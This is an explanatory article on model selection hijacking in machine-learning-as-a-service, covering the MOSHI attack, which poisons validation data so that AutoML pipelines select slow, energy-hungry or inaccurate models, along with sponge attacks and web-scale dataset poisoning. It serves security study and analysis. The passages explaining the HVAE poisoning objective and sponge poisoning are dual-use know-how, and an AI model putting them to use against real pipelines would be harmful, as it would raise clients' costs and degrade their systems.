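# Attacks on model selection in machine learning as a service

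## How a model is chosen in outsourced machine learning, and who can influence the choice

Model selection is the step in machine learning at which a person, or more often a program, chooses one of several trained models to use. An attack on model selection is an attempt to influence that choice. It succeeds if a less accurate, slower or more expensive model is chosen over the one that should have been. The attacker does not have to tamper with the chosen model or cause it to make errors once it is running.

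Model selection is most exposed to attack when a company outsources it. In machine learning as a service (MLaaS), a client hands training, and often the choice of model, to an outside provider. The client sends data and a few settings, and the provider trains many models, compares them and returns one. Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell such services, usually under the name AutoML (automated machine learning).

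Security research on machine learning has mostly studied corrupted training data and inputs that trick a finished model. In *Moshi Moshi?*, Petrucci, Pajola and colleagues (2025) presented what they call the first attack on the selection step, model selection hijacking (MOSHI), which alters only the data used to rank the models.

### From data to a winner

In supervised learning, the most common form of machine learning, a program learns from labelled samples, each pairing an input, such as a photograph, with the right answer, such as "cat". Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers fit the labels. Some settings, called hyperparameters, must be chosen before training starts. Examples are the number of layers in a neural network and the learning rate, which is the size of each adjustment. Nobody knows in advance which values will work best, so people usually train a model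 with each of many combinations of values and compare the results. Each trained model is a candidate, and the set of combinations they come from is the search space.

The simplest way to cover a search space is grid search, which involves listing a few values for each hyperparameter and training a model with every combination. To recognise handwritten digits, Petrucci and colleagues listed ten options for the number of layers, three for layer width and six for the learning rate, which makes 180 candidates. Each added hyperparameter multiplies the number of combinations, so the computation required grows quickly. Commercial services therefore tend to use the results of early trials to decide which combinations to try next.

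Comparing the candidates on their training data would be a mistake, because a model can do well there by memorising it. *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (Seldin, 2026) gives an extreme case, the "nearest neighbour" rule, which labels a new case by copying the label of the most similar training sample. The rule makes no errors on its training data, because each training sample is most similar to itself. It does make errors on new cases, and its perfect training score doesn't indicate how many.

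The remedy is to divide the data into three sets. The training set is used to train the candidate models. The validation set is labelled data kept out of training and used to rank them. The test set is held back until a model has been chosen, then used to estimate how that model will perform. In the hold-out method, the data is divided only once, and every candidate uses the same training and validation sets.

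What the client really wants is the candidate with the lowest average error on all the cases it will ever meet. Nobody can compute that figure, so the validation loss stands in for it: the average penalty for a candidate's errors on the validation set. With $m$ validation samples, each an input $x_i$ with label $y_i$, and a penalty function $\ell$, the rule is

$$h^{*}=\arg\min_{h\in\mathcal{H}} L_{\text{val}}(h),\qquad L_{\text{val}}(h)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ell\big(h(x_i),y_i\big)$$

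where $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of candidates and $h^{*}$ the winner. In words: choose the candidate with the lowest validation loss. The validation data appear in the formula and the training data do not (they have already done their work in producing the candidates). Anyone who changes the pairs $x_i, y_i$ can change the winner without touching a single model.

The choice of model depends heavily on the penalty. The simplest is the zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Its average is the error rate, and accuracy is one minus that. Cross-entropy loss, also known as log loss, takes confidence into account. A classifier normally gives a probability for each possible label, and the penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct one. The penalty is about 0.05 for a probability of 0.95, 0.92 for 0.4, and 4.6 for 0.01, and it has no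 upper limit.

The model with the highest accuracy can have a higher cross-entropy loss than a less accurate one. Suppose one model classifies nine out of ten samples correctly with probability 0.95 and assigns only 0.01 to the true label of the tenth. Its accuracy is 90% and its loss is 0.51, about nine tenths of which comes from the single confident mistake. A second, less confident model classifies eight samples correctly with probability 0.8 and misclassifies the other two, assigning 0.4 to the true label. Its accuracy is 80%, but its loss is 0.36, so it is selected under the formula above.

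A penalty can also reflect how much money errors cost. In Seldin's fire alarm example, a missed fire costs a house worth 3,000,000 Danish kroner and a false alarm costs 2,000 kroner for the fire brigade, so a sensible penalty would weigh a missed fire 1,500 times as heavily as a false alarm. The standard penalties don't account for these costs, and none includes the cost of running the model.

### The winner's score, and how often the winner is a matter of luck

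The validation loss is a fair estimate of any one candidate's performance, but not of the winner's, because the winner is the candidate that this particular set of samples suited best. Seldin compares the situation to choosing an archer for a competition after seeing each one take a single shot. If there are enough poor archers, one of them will probably hit the bull's eye. This is why a separate test set is needed. A test set becomes a validation set, whatever its label, once someone uses it to compare two models and keeps the better one.

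Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured how much choosing a model on the test set inflates its accuracy when everyone is honest. They trained a model on each of 30 random hyperparameter settings, then picked one winner by validation accuracy and another by test accuracy. They repeated this 30 times for each of eight architectures on each of five benchmarks, training 36,000 models in all. Choosing on the test set inflated accuracy only slightly. For 20 of the 24 pairs of architecture and benchmark in their main comparison, the average gain was smaller than the ordinary variation between repeated runs.

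They find this reassuring, and it probably is for a researcher comparing methods. Another of their results is less reassuring for someone securing a selection stage. The two winners had the same test accuracy in 48.3% of runs on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and in 12.9% of runs on a paraphrase-detection task, nearly always because both rules had picked the same setting. In the remaining runs, two samples drawn from the same pool produced different winners without any attacker. The top candidates often score so closely that a small change can reorder them.

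However, that has limited significance because those runs varied settings such as the learning rate and the number of training steps within one architecture, and a model trained at a different learning rate is no slower to run. Changing the ranking of candidate models increases the compute needed to run the selected model only when the search space contains models of different sizes.

When data is scarce, reserving some only for validation can seem wasteful, and k-fold cross-validation is the common alternative. It splits the data into k equal parts, or folds. For each hyperparameter setting, it trains k models, each time leaving out one fold and validating on it. The method then selects the setting with the lowest average loss and trains a final model on all the data. Seldin calls it a fairly robust heuristic without theoretical guarantees. Every row is used for both training and validation,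 so nobody can tamper with the validation data alone. With three folds, for example, each row helps train two of the three models and validate the third.

### Three candidates

Take three candidates for the same task:

| Candidate | Validation loss | Time per prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 10 ms |
| B | 0.11 | 20 ms |
| C | 0.12 | 40 ms |

The rule picks A, which here is also the cheapest, but the scores are so close that most users would never notice the difference. If the loss is cross-entropy, A's loss of 0.10 means that it gives the correct label a geometric average probability of about 90.5%, compared with 89.6% for B and 88.7% for C.

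They might notice that C makes the bill higher. At ten million predictions a day, handled one after another, A needs about 28 machine-hours and C about 111, so A needs two machines running around the clock and C needs five. On a battery-powered device, C would shorten the battery life, and in a system that has to react in real time, its 40 milliseconds per prediction may be too slow.

The validation loss reflects none of this. If C had scored 0.10 and A 0.12, the same rule would have picked C, and the client would be using four times as much computing time for an improvement of 0.02, without any warning that there had been a choice to make. An attacker who wants C to win therefore only has to change the difference between the two losses by slightly more than 0.02. The selected model will still look decent because C is a decent model.

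Chance can also erase or reverse a gap of this size. When a candidate with a true error rate of 10% is tested on 1,000 validation samples, its measured error rate has a standard deviation of 0.95 percentage points. A client who sees the ranking change slightly from one month to the next therefore has no particular reason to suspect tampering.

### What the large services do

The documentation of the commercial services follows the textbook procedure in outline, but the details decide who could interfere.

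Google's AutoML service, formerly part of Vertex AI, is now part of the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. According to Google Cloud's *Data splits for tabular data*, the client supplies one dataset, and by default the platform randomly assigns 80% of the rows to training, 10% to validation and 10% to testing. The client can change the percentages, split by date, or add a column that marks each row as TRAIN, VALIDATE or TEST. Training again on the same data produces the same random split, so retraining does not replace a split that was unlucky or doctored.

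The platform then trains models with different combinations of preprocessing, architecture and hyperparameters, using their results on the validation set to guide which combinations it tries next. For classification and regression, it then trains two more models. It trains the first, an evaluation model, with the best settings on the training and validation sets and measures it on the test set. It trains the second, which will serve predictions, on all three sets.

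Because of this last step, the model in service differs slightly from the one that was tested, and the validation rows become training data. Petrucci and colleagues stress that their attack leaves every trained model clean, which makes it hard to detect. On a service that retrains this way, samples planted in the validation set would also be used to train the final model. The attack would then leave traces that are absent in the laboratory setting, though they may not be easy to find.

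On Azure, Microsoft requires the client to supply training data, but a separate validation set is optional. Without one, the service holds out 10% of the data for validation if there are more than 20,000 rows. It uses three-fold cross-validation for 1,000 to 20,000 rows and ten-fold cross-validation for fewer than 1,000. An older version of Azure's software development kit, for which support ended in June 2026, gave clients finer control. Microsoft's *Configure training, validation, cross-validation, and test data in automated machine learning* describes how they could also define the folds in the data file, using a column of ones and zeros to mark which rows were for training and which were for validation. A test set was optional in that version, as it is in the drag-and-drop tool that Microsoft's *AutoML Classification* describes. A client who doesn't supply one can judge the selected model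 only by its validation score, which is optimistic.

As for the metric that decides, the client picks it from a list or accepts the default:

- On Azure, the "primary metric" is the one the service optimises for model selection, and for classification Microsoft makes accuracy the default. The alternatives are variants of precision, recall and the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.
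- At Google, the default for yes-or-no classification in an older edition of the programming reference is the area under the ROC curve, computed over the validation set. Google Cloud offers log loss as an alternative.
- For Amazon's SageMaker Autopilot, AWS's *AutoMLJobObjective* defines the objective as a measure of predictive quality on the validation dataset. Its options for binary classification include accuracy, F1 (a combination of precision and recall) and the area under the ROC curve, and for regression various averages of the prediction error.

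Choosing the model with the lowest validation loss is therefore more a textbook rule than the industry default, and an attack designed against cross-entropy may not work against a service that ranks models by accuracy. The listed metrics all measure how good the predictions are, and none of them covers latency, energy or price.

Clients can take a model's computational demands into account in other ways. Google Cloud's *Tabular Workflow for End-to-End AutoML* lets them limit the search space and shrink the final model, either by distillation (training a small model to imitate a large one) or by combining fewer models into it. Microsoft points out that a client may choose a different winner after the run, using whatever metric suits the business. Azure also has limits on the number of trials, 1,000 by default, and on the time they take, but these restrict only the search, not the computation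 the resulting model needs. The client has to think of using these options. A client who accepts the defaults and receives C instead of A can't tell from the deciding score that anything is wrong with C's running time.

### What an outsider can touch

The procedure has six inputs that could change the winner. The table shows how each might do so for the three candidates above.

| Input | Who normally sets it | A change that would favour C |
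|---|---|---|
| Validation data | The client, or whoever supplied the client's data | Add samples on which A and B do badly and C does well |
| Split | The service by default; the client if it marks the rows | Move the rows that suit C into the validation set |
| Training data | The client or its supplier | Add samples that spoil A and B during training |
| Search space | The service by default; the client can narrow it | Remove the settings that produce A and B |
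| Metric | The client, from the service's list | Switch to a measure on which C happens to lead |
| Budget | The client, within the service's limits | End the search before it reaches A and B |

Altered data is easier to hide than a change to the metric, the search space or the budget, because it sits among thousands or millions of rows that nobody reads. The other three are set in a few lines of a job's configuration, and anyone who compares those lines with last month's will see the change.

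The services' defaults also hinder attackers. Suppose a file contains 1,000 poisoned samples (samples inserted or altered to change what the pipeline produces) and Google's service splits it at random. About 100 of them will land in the validation set and about 800 in the training set, and the attacker cannot choose which. Azure uses cross-validation for files of 20,000 rows or fewer, so it uses every poisoned row to train some models and evaluate others. An attack on the validation set alone, such as MOSHI, needs a validation set that the attacker can access separately. That requires a separate validation file from the client, rows marked by hand for validation, or a public dataset that is already split.

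### Who might do it, and who pays

One act of tampering reaches the most victims when the dataset is public. Hugging Face and Kaggle, two websites that host datasets for anyone to download, offer many that are already split into training, validation and test sets so that researchers can reproduce each other's results. Petrucci and colleagues note that some have been downloaded hundreds of thousands of times. In *Model Selection Hijacking Adversarial Attack*, the peer-reviewed version of the MOSHI work from April 2026, Pajola, Petrucci and colleagues add that hundreds of projects reuse the same splits. The publisher of such a dataset, or anyone who takes over the publisher's account, could bias model selection in all of those projects.

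The attack would harm downstream users, but the publisher's motive is less clear. The aim could be sabotage, or spreading an architecture whose weaknesses the publisher knows. The publisher would also have only partial knowledge of the candidate models, since each project trains its own.

Common practice increases the risk of using public validation data. Fregonara and colleagues point out that the official test labels of some well-known benchmarks are not public, so developers tune their models and report their results on the same public split. The standard example code for PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, evaluates the model on the validation split after every pass through the training data and keeps the version that scores best. If someone had poisoned that split, the developer would choose the wrong model and then confirm the choice on the same poisoned samples.

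A data supplier is closer to the target. In MLaaS the client often provides the validation data, and may have obtained it from someone else, such as a labelling firm, a business partner or a company that runs the sensors. A supplier with a grudge or a competing product would know whose model it was spoiling. The attack leaves the client with wrong or slow predictions, and it can also cost the provider money, depending on the contract. If the client pays by the machine-hour, a slow model raises the client's bill and the provider's income. If the provider charges a fixed price per prediction, the extra machine-hours that C needs reduce the provider's margin.

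Insiders need less skill than either. An employee or contractor with write access to the client's storage or the provider's job settings can alter any item listed in the table above. They may also be able to inspect the trained candidates, which makes it much easier to work out which samples would worsen A's results but not C's. The motive could be a bribe or a quarrel with the employer, and the employer or its customers bear the loss.

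The provider can also influence the choice. Petrucci and colleagues imagine one that supplies tampered validation sets so that clients choose models that predict well but use more energy, and then bills them for that energy. Pajola and colleagues add that a provider could also nudge clients towards architectures that leak more information.

A dishonest provider that trains the models, compares them and reports the result does not need to poison any data, because it could simply return C and claim that C scored best. Poisoning makes sense for such a provider only if the client can check the comparison, for example by receiving all the candidates and the validation set and repeating the ranking. The client would then detect a false report immediately, but a poisoned validation set would still produce the same winner. The scenario therefore concerns clients who verify the ranking but not the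 data. It also assumes billing by consumption, since under a fixed price the provider would pay for the extra consumption itself.

### Evidence that shared data can be altered

It has been clear for some years that tampering with shared datasets is feasible. The best-known demonstration is *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023). Many very large image datasets are lists of web addresses rather than the images themselves, and some of the addresses belong to domains whose registration has lapsed. Anyone who buys such a domain can serve different pictures to everyone who later downloads the dataset. The researchers calculated that 60 dollars would have been enough to poison 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which each contain several hundred million captioned images. They described a similar weakness in datasets built from periodic copies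 of Wikipedia, where a malicious edit made just before a copy is taken ends up in the dataset even if an editor removes it minutes later.

This attack targeted training data and applies only partly to validation data. In a huge training set, 0.01% of the data is tens of thousands of images, but in a validation set of 10,000 samples it is one sample. Many smaller datasets are also stored in full on the host's servers, so an attacker can't change them through an expired domain and would need access to the publisher's account or the host's systems. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that a host can be breached. However, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, traced it mainly to an effort to learn how an evaluation's scorer worked, so it is not evidence that datasets were altered.

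No one appears to have documented a real deployment in which an attacker changed the choice of model by poisoning the validation data. Pajola and colleagues cite no such case, and their own evidence comes from laboratory benchmarks. This is only a weak reason to rank the threat below ordinary data poisoning, because a victim who received C instead of A would have a properly trained model with a normal-looking score and might attribute the higher bill to heavy use.

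## How poisoned validation data favours a chosen model

To make a particular candidate win, an attacker needs validation samples that worsen its rivals' scores more than its own. MOSHI produces such samples automatically. *Model Selection Hijacking Attack* (Petrucci, 2024), a master's thesis at the University of Padua, first used the idea to make a selection stage pick models that use a lot of energy. The two later papers extended it to models that are slow or predict badly.

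The attacker first measures every candidate on the property to be raised, such as running time. The attacker then trains a generative network to make samples on which candidates with low values of that property have high losses, and replaces some or all of the validation set with these samples. The victim's program ranks the unmodified candidates by the same procedure as before.

### What the attacker has to know

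Petrucci and colleagues assume a victim who uses the hold-out method and picks the candidate model with the lowest validation loss. Their attacker can read both the training and validation sets but can edit only the validation set, and cannot control the selection code, the penalty function or the selection rule.

The attack has white-box and black-box versions, which differ in what the attacker knows about the candidate models. A white-box attacker has the trained candidates, including their parameters, and can run them at will. A black-box attacker knows only their architectures and has to train substitute models. The black-box version relies on transferability, which means that inputs crafted to fool one model often fool others, even those with a different architecture or different training data.

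The white-box attacker in MOSHI has full access to the models, and the black-box attacker knows the search space from which the victim builds them. The abstracts give a different impression. Petrucci and colleagues (2025) write that the attack works "even without prior knowledge of the system", and Pajola and colleagues (2026) describe poisoning the validation set "without any access to training data, model internals, or system configuration". The 2026 wording is defensible if "access" means the ability to change something, since MOSHI changes only validation samples, but it is wrong if "access" includes reading. The threat model is therefore a better guide than the abstracts for assessing the risk to a real system.

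Even the black-box attacker in the experiments was well informed. For digit recognition, Petrucci and colleagues trained 180 candidates and 180 stand-ins in the same way. The stand-ins seem to have shared the victim's training data and exact list of settings, and to have differed only because of the randomness of training. An attacker who publishes a public dataset would have to guess the list of settings and would probably build worse stand-ins.

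The attacker also needs to know how the victim scores the candidate models, which the threat model doesn't list. The generator learns from the victim's validation loss on the samples it produces, so a generator trained on cross-entropy may be ineffective against a service that ranks by accuracy.

### The four hijack metrics

The hijack metric is the property that the attacker wants to be high in the chosen model. Petrucci and colleagues tried four:

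- The candidate's loss on the original, clean validation set. A high value means poor predictions, so the attacker wants the worst predictor to win.
- Latency, which they measured as the time a candidate takes to process a given set of inputs.
- Energy use, as estimated by a program that simulates a specialised chip.
- The number of non-zero activations, also called the $\ell_0$ norm. An activation is the number that one artificial neuron passes on to the next layer.

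The attack needs only one number per candidate model, which the attacker can work out before training the generator. The number can therefore come from a stopwatch, a simulator or a price list, and Petrucci and colleagues point out that other attackers could define other metrics.

It does matter how well a black-box attacker can estimate that number from stand-ins. Latency depends mostly on the architecture, so a stand-in with the same layers should take about as long as the original. The clean loss and the count of non-zero activations also depend on the trained weights, so a stand-in may give less accurate values for them.

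### Sponge attacks, and why non-zero activations cost energy

The two energy metrics come from research on sponge attacks, which increase the energy a model uses but do not interfere with model selection.

Many neural networks pass their activations through a function called ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. Multiplying by zero adds nothing to the result, so some specialised chips skip these multiplications to save energy. The saving can be large. Cinà, Demontis and colleagues (2022), in *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning*, cite an earlier measurement that on average 44% of the operations in the networks studied were additions or multiplications with zeros. The number of zeros varies with the input and the model, and an attacker who can reduce it can remove the saving.

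In *Sponge Examples*, Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020) attacked models with sponge examples, which are inputs designed to use as much time or energy as possible for their size. The effect is greatest on language models, because they split text into pieces called tokens and do more work when there are more of them. The word "Athazagoraphobia" makes four tokens with a common English dictionary, but a single typing error turns it into seven. By exploiting this and provoking long outputs, the researchers increased the energy use and latency of some translation models by a factor of around 30. With inputs of 50 characters, they increased the response time of Microsoft's Azure translator from 1 millisecond to as much as 6 seconds.

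Attackers have much less scope with image models, which normally rescale every picture to the same size. They can only reduce the number of zeros, and this raised the estimated energy use by 1 to 3% over natural images. *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks* (2024) describes simpler attacks on vision models that have a similar effect and take a fraction of the computing time to prepare.

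The energy that one image uses is too small to measure reliably on an ordinary graphics card, so Shumailov and colleagues wrote a simulator. It counts a model's operations and memory accesses, and assigns 3.7 picojoules to each multiplication and 1,950 picojoules to fetching one 32-bit number from main memory. Petrucci and colleagues adapted this code for MOSHI's energy metric. The simulator estimates energy use for one kind of chip that skips zeros, so a client whose hardware doesn't skip them would see different energy use. It was incompatible with Petrucci and colleagues' speech-recognition models, so they counted non-zero activations instead.

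Sponge poisoning moves the attack from the input to the training. Cinà and colleagues consider a client who outsources training and checks only that the returned model is accurate enough. The attacker, who controls some of the training updates, makes the model use more energy on every input. In those updates, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(x,y,w)-\lambda E(x,w)$$

where $w$ stands for the model's weights, $\mathcal{L}$ is the usual loss, $E$ measures how many neurons produce a non-zero activation, and $\lambda$ sets how much the attacker cares about energy relative to accuracy.

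A count of non-zero activations is hard to optimise because each activation's contribution jumps from 0 to 1, leaving no useful gradient for training. Cinà and colleagues replace the count with a smooth approximation, in which an activation $\phi$ contributes $\phi^2/(\phi^2+\sigma)$. With $\sigma=0.0001$, activations of 0, 0.1 and 5 contribute 0, 0.99 and almost exactly 1, respectively. Shumailov and colleagues had used the $\ell_2$ norm, which measures how large the activations are. When Cinà and colleagues trained with that norm, the activations grew but no more of them became non-zero, and energy use mostly stayed level or fell. A chip that skips zeros uses as much energy to multiply by 0.1 as by 5, so larger activations alone do not increase energy use.

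With the smooth count, the attack worked. The worst case was a large image network trained on photographs of celebrities. When the attacker controlled 15% of the updates, the model used 57% more energy in simulation than a clean one. Skipping zeros had been saving the chip 37% of the energy, but after the attack it saved less than 2%. Accuracy rose slightly, from 77.1% to 79.7%, so a client who checked only accuracy would not have noticed the attack. For a smaller network on CIFAR-10, energy use rose by 23% and accuracy fell from 92.3% to 90.9%.

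In a later variant of the sponge attack, called SkipSponge, the attacker edits the weights of a finished model directly and doesn't need to take part in training. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026) describes this variant and extends sponge attacks to networks that compute with pulses.

MOSHI uses the same measurements as this work but a different mechanism. A sponge attack makes a model use more resources than it should, whereas MOSHI leaves each model's resource use unchanged and gets the victim to pick a different model. The most it can add is therefore the difference in resource use between the legitimate winner and the most resource-intensive candidate. This difference is negligible if all the candidates use about the same resources, but if they range from one layer to ten, as in the digit-recognition grid, it may exceed the increase that a sponge attack could cause in a single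 network.

Cinà and colleagues use the count of non-zero activations to compare two versions of the same network. MOSHI also uses it to compare networks of different sizes, where it partly measures size, because a network with more neurons has more activations that can be non-zero. The count is also only a rough guide to the amount of computation. In a fully connected network, a non-zero activation causes 32 multiplications if the next layer has 32 neurons and 128 if it has 128, yet it counts as one in both cases. Petrucci and colleagues do show the count and the simulated energy moving together in networks of one to ten layers, though all of those networks had 32 neurons per layer.

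### A network that produces labelled samples

The generator in MOSHI is a modified variational autoencoder. An ordinary autoencoder consists of two networks trained together. The encoder compresses a sample, such as an image of a handwritten digit, into a short list of numbers called a code. The decoder is trained to rebuild the image from the code. Because the code is so short, the networks have to learn what the images have in common to rebuild them accurately.

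An ordinary autoencoder is poor at making new images because nobody knows which codes stand for plausible digits, and a code picked at random usually decodes to a smudge. A variational autoencoder solves this by giving each image a small cloud of possible codes instead of one, and by keeping all the clouds close to a standard bell curve. After training, anyone can draw random numbers from the bell curve, pass them to the decoder and get a new image.

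The conditional version also receives the label, so a user can request a new "7" rather than an arbitrary digit. MOSHI needs this because each validation sample pairs an input with a label, and a candidate's loss depends on both.

Training a variational autoencoder reduces the sum of two penalties. The first, the reconstruction loss $L_{\text{rec}}$, measures how much the rebuilt sample differs from the original. The second, $L_{\text{KLD}}$, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it measures how far the distributions of codes are from the bell curve, and it is zero if they match it exactly.

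### The hijack cost

The hijacking VAE (HVAE) adds a term that depends on how the candidates perform on the generated samples. To compute it, the attacker first gives each candidate a weight. Let $M(h)$ be the hijack metric of candidate $h$, measured on the clean validation set, and let $M_{\max}$ and $M_{\min}$ be the highest and lowest values among the candidates. The weight is

$$\alpha(h)=\frac{M_{\max}-M(h)}{M_{\max}-M_{\min}}$$

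The candidate with the highest metric, which the attacker wants to win, gets a weight of 0. The candidate with the lowest metric gets a weight of 1, and the others get weights in between. The weights stay fixed throughout the generator's training.

The hijack cost is the average of the candidates' losses on the generated samples, with each loss multiplied by the candidate's weight:

$$Hj_{\text{cost}}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{H}|}\sum_{h\in\mathcal{H}}\alpha(h)\,L_{\text{gen}}(h)$$

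Here $|\mathcal{H}|$ is the number of candidates and $L_{\text{gen}}(h)$ is the loss of candidate $h$ on the generated samples. The cost is high when the candidates that the attacker wants to lose do badly. The generator's training then minimises

$$L_{\text{HVAE}}=\left(L_{\text{rec}}+L_{\text{KLD}}-Hj_{\text{cost}}\right)^2$$

According to Petrucci and colleagues, reducing the first term keeps the samples similar to real ones, reducing the second keeps the codes usable for generating new samples, and the minus sign before the third means that training should increase the hijack cost.

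At each training step, the HVAE compresses and rebuilds a real sample, which gives the first two terms. It then decodes random noise into new samples, and every candidate classifies them, which gives the hijack cost. Finally, the program adjusts the HVAE's weights to reduce the squared total, leaving the candidates' weights unchanged. This requires calculating how a small change in a generated sample would alter each candidate's loss, so the attacker needs the candidates or stand-ins for them, not just a record of their scores. The amount of computation also grows with the number of candidates, since each step involves all of them.

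### The attack on candidates A, B and C

Of the three candidates from the previous section, A is the fastest at 10 milliseconds, B takes 20 and C is the slowest at 40. With latency as the hijack metric, A's weight is $(40-10)/(40-10)=1$, B's is $(40-20)/(40-10)=2/3$ and C's is 0.

Suppose the trained generator produces samples on which the candidates have losses of 3.0, 2.5 and 2.8. The hijack cost is

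$$\frac{1\times 3.0+\tfrac{2}{3}\times 2.5+0\times 2.8}{3}\approx 1.56$$

The attacker now replaces 10% of the validation set with these samples. Each candidate's new validation loss is nine tenths of its old loss plus one tenth of its loss on the poisoned samples (assuming that the 90% that remains is typical of the whole):

| Candidate | Weight | Clean loss | Loss on poisoned samples | Loss on the mixture |
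|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.10 | 3.0 | 0.390 |
| B | 2/3 | 0.11 | 2.5 | 0.349 |
| C | 0 | 0.12 | 2.8 | 0.388 |

B is selected, so the client gets a model that takes twice as long per prediction as A, but not C, which takes four times as long. Raising the proportion of poisoned samples would not get C selected, because B also has the lowest loss on those samples. If the whole validation set were replaced, B would still be selected, with a loss of 2.5.

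Petrucci and colleagues measure such outcomes with an effectiveness score (ESF). If $h^{*}$ is the legitimate winner and $\tilde{h}$ the winner on the poisoned data, then

$$\text{ESF}=\frac{M(\tilde{h})-M(h^{*})}{M_{\max}-M(h^{*})}$$

The score uses latency and energy measured on the test set, and loss measured on the clean validation set. A score of 1 means the candidate with the highest value won, and 0 usually means the winner stayed the same. The score is negative if the new winner has a lower value than the old one. In the example, the score is $(20-10)/(40-10)\approx 0.33$. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts with a score above zero, so this attempt counts as a full success even though the attacker's preferred candidate lost.

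The score is undefined if the legitimate winner already has the highest metric, because the denominator is then zero. When the hijack metric is the clean loss, the score can't be negative, because the legitimate winner is by definition the candidate with the lowest clean loss. Any other winner has a higher loss, barring ties, and counts as a success, so picking one of the 180 digit-recognition candidates at random would succeed 179 times out of 180. A high success rate on this metric shows that the poison disrupted the ranking, but not that the attacker controlled it, so the size of the score is more informative than the success rate.

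### Weaknesses in the objective

The formulas have some consequences that an attacker would not want. What follows is analysis of the published objective and not an experimental result.

Nothing in the objective lowers the favoured candidate's loss. C's weight is 0, so its loss on the generated samples does not affect the hijack cost. In the example, C would have won if that loss had been 2.0 instead of 2.8, since its loss on the mixture would have been 0.308. The hijack cost would still have been 1.56, as it would if C's loss had been 10 and C had finished far behind the others.

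Whether C does well therefore depends on how much the candidates' mistakes overlap. There is some reason to expect a large overlap, because all the candidates learned the same task from the same data, and transferability means that a sample that fools A will often fool C as well. This helps a black-box attacker, since poison made with stand-ins is likely to raise the losses of the real candidates. But raising every candidate's loss is not enough to change which one is selected. The attack works only if the *differences* between the losses also carry over from the stand-ins to the real candidates, which is a stronger requirement.

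The average in the hijack cost also hides differences among the rivals. A loss of about 4.67 for A and 0 for B would also give 1.56, and B would then win easily. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so in a long list of candidates, a few confidently wrong rivals could account for most of the hijack cost while other rivals' losses barely rise.

The weights can also fail to separate the candidates. If the list included a fourth candidate that took 400 milliseconds, the weights of A, B and C would be 1, 0.97 and 0.92. The generator would then try to penalise all three about equally, and the attack would depend on the slow fourth candidate doing well by chance.

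The square causes a different problem. Its minimum is zero, which it reaches when the hijack cost equals the sum of the other two terms, so the objective balances the hijack cost against those terms instead of maximising it. If the reconstruction loss and the divergence add up to 0.5 and the hijack cost is 1.56, the total is about $-1.06$ and its square is about 1.1. Training can then reduce the square only by lowering the hijack cost, which weakens the poison, or by raising the other two terms, for example by making the samples look less like real data. Petrucci and colleagues describe training as raising the hijack cost and lowering the other terms, but this holds only while the hijack cost is less than the sum of the other two.

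A plausible reason to keep the square is that, without it, the generator could reduce its objective forever by making the candidates' losses larger and larger. With the square, however, very different generators can get the same perfect score of zero. One might produce natural-looking samples that barely affect the ranking, with 0.2 on each side, while another might produce noise and huge losses, with 50 on each side.

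This may explain why the reconstruction loss and the hijack cost followed the same trend when Petrucci and colleagues trained an HVAE against all 180 digit-recognition candidates. They attribute this to a conflict between the goals, since samples that sway the selection can't also resemble the originals. An objective that rewards keeping the two sides equal would also produce this trend. Their plot shows only the trends, not the real values, so we can't tell from it which explanation is right.

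These weaknesses don't reliably protect a defender. A white-box attacker can compute every candidate's loss on the poisoned validation set before planting it. If B would win instead of C, the attacker can retrain the generator or keep only the samples that favour C. An attacker could also use an objective that directly rewards a low loss for C compared with its closest rival. In the published experiments, a failed attack may therefore have failed because of this particular objective, not because the selection stage was hard to manipulate.

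## What the hijacking experiments found

All the published results on MOSHI come from one research group, which tested the attack on three small classification tasks. In the abstract of the 2025 paper, Petrucci and colleagues report an average success rate of 75.42%, with increases of 83.33% in latency and up to 105.85% in energy use. These averages depend heavily on the easiest task, handwritten digits. On the other two tasks, attacks on the full list of candidate models barely raised the chosen model's latency or energy use, and some lowered them.

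### Three tasks and their candidates

The first task used MNIST, a standard set of small images of digits in ten classes, and the candidates were plain, fully connected networks of one to ten layers. The second used CIFAR-10, a set of images also in ten classes, for which Petrucci and colleagues trained DenseNets with two to eight blocks. In a DenseNet, each layer in a block receives the outputs of all the earlier layers in that block. The third used Speech Commands, a set of one-second recordings of 35 spoken words, and the candidates had two to eight convolutional layers.

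The search space contained 180 candidate models for MNIST, 42 for CIFAR-10 and 16 for Speech Commands. The researchers trained each candidate twice, once as the victim's candidate and once as the black-box attacker's stand-in. That makes 476 models, although the paper reports 472.

They also attacked subsets of each list, treating every subset as a separate victim with its own legitimate winner. Grouping the MNIST candidates by learning rate gives six sets of 30. Grouping them by learning rate and layer width gives 18 sets of 10, whose members differ only in depth. Every candidate therefore appears in three sets, counting the full list, so the results for different sets are not independent. The paper reports no repeated runs, so it is unclear how much the outcome would vary if the attacker retrained the same generator from a different random start.

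In the main experiment, poisoned samples replaced the entire validation set. A second experiment replaced 10%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of it.

### How often the attack succeeded

The table gives attack success rates for full replacement in percent, with the white-box result before the slash and the black-box result after it. Dashes appear where the speech models have no simulated energy figures.

| Task and sets | Clean loss | Latency | Simulated energy | Non-zero activations |
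|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 set of 180 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| MNIST, 6 sets of 30 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 66.7 / 66.7 | 83.3 / 83.3 |
| MNIST, 18 sets of 10 | 100 / 100 | 94.4 / 83.3 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| CIFAR-10, 1 set of 42 | 100 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| CIFAR-10, 2 sets of 21 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 50 | 100 / 50 | 100 / 100 |
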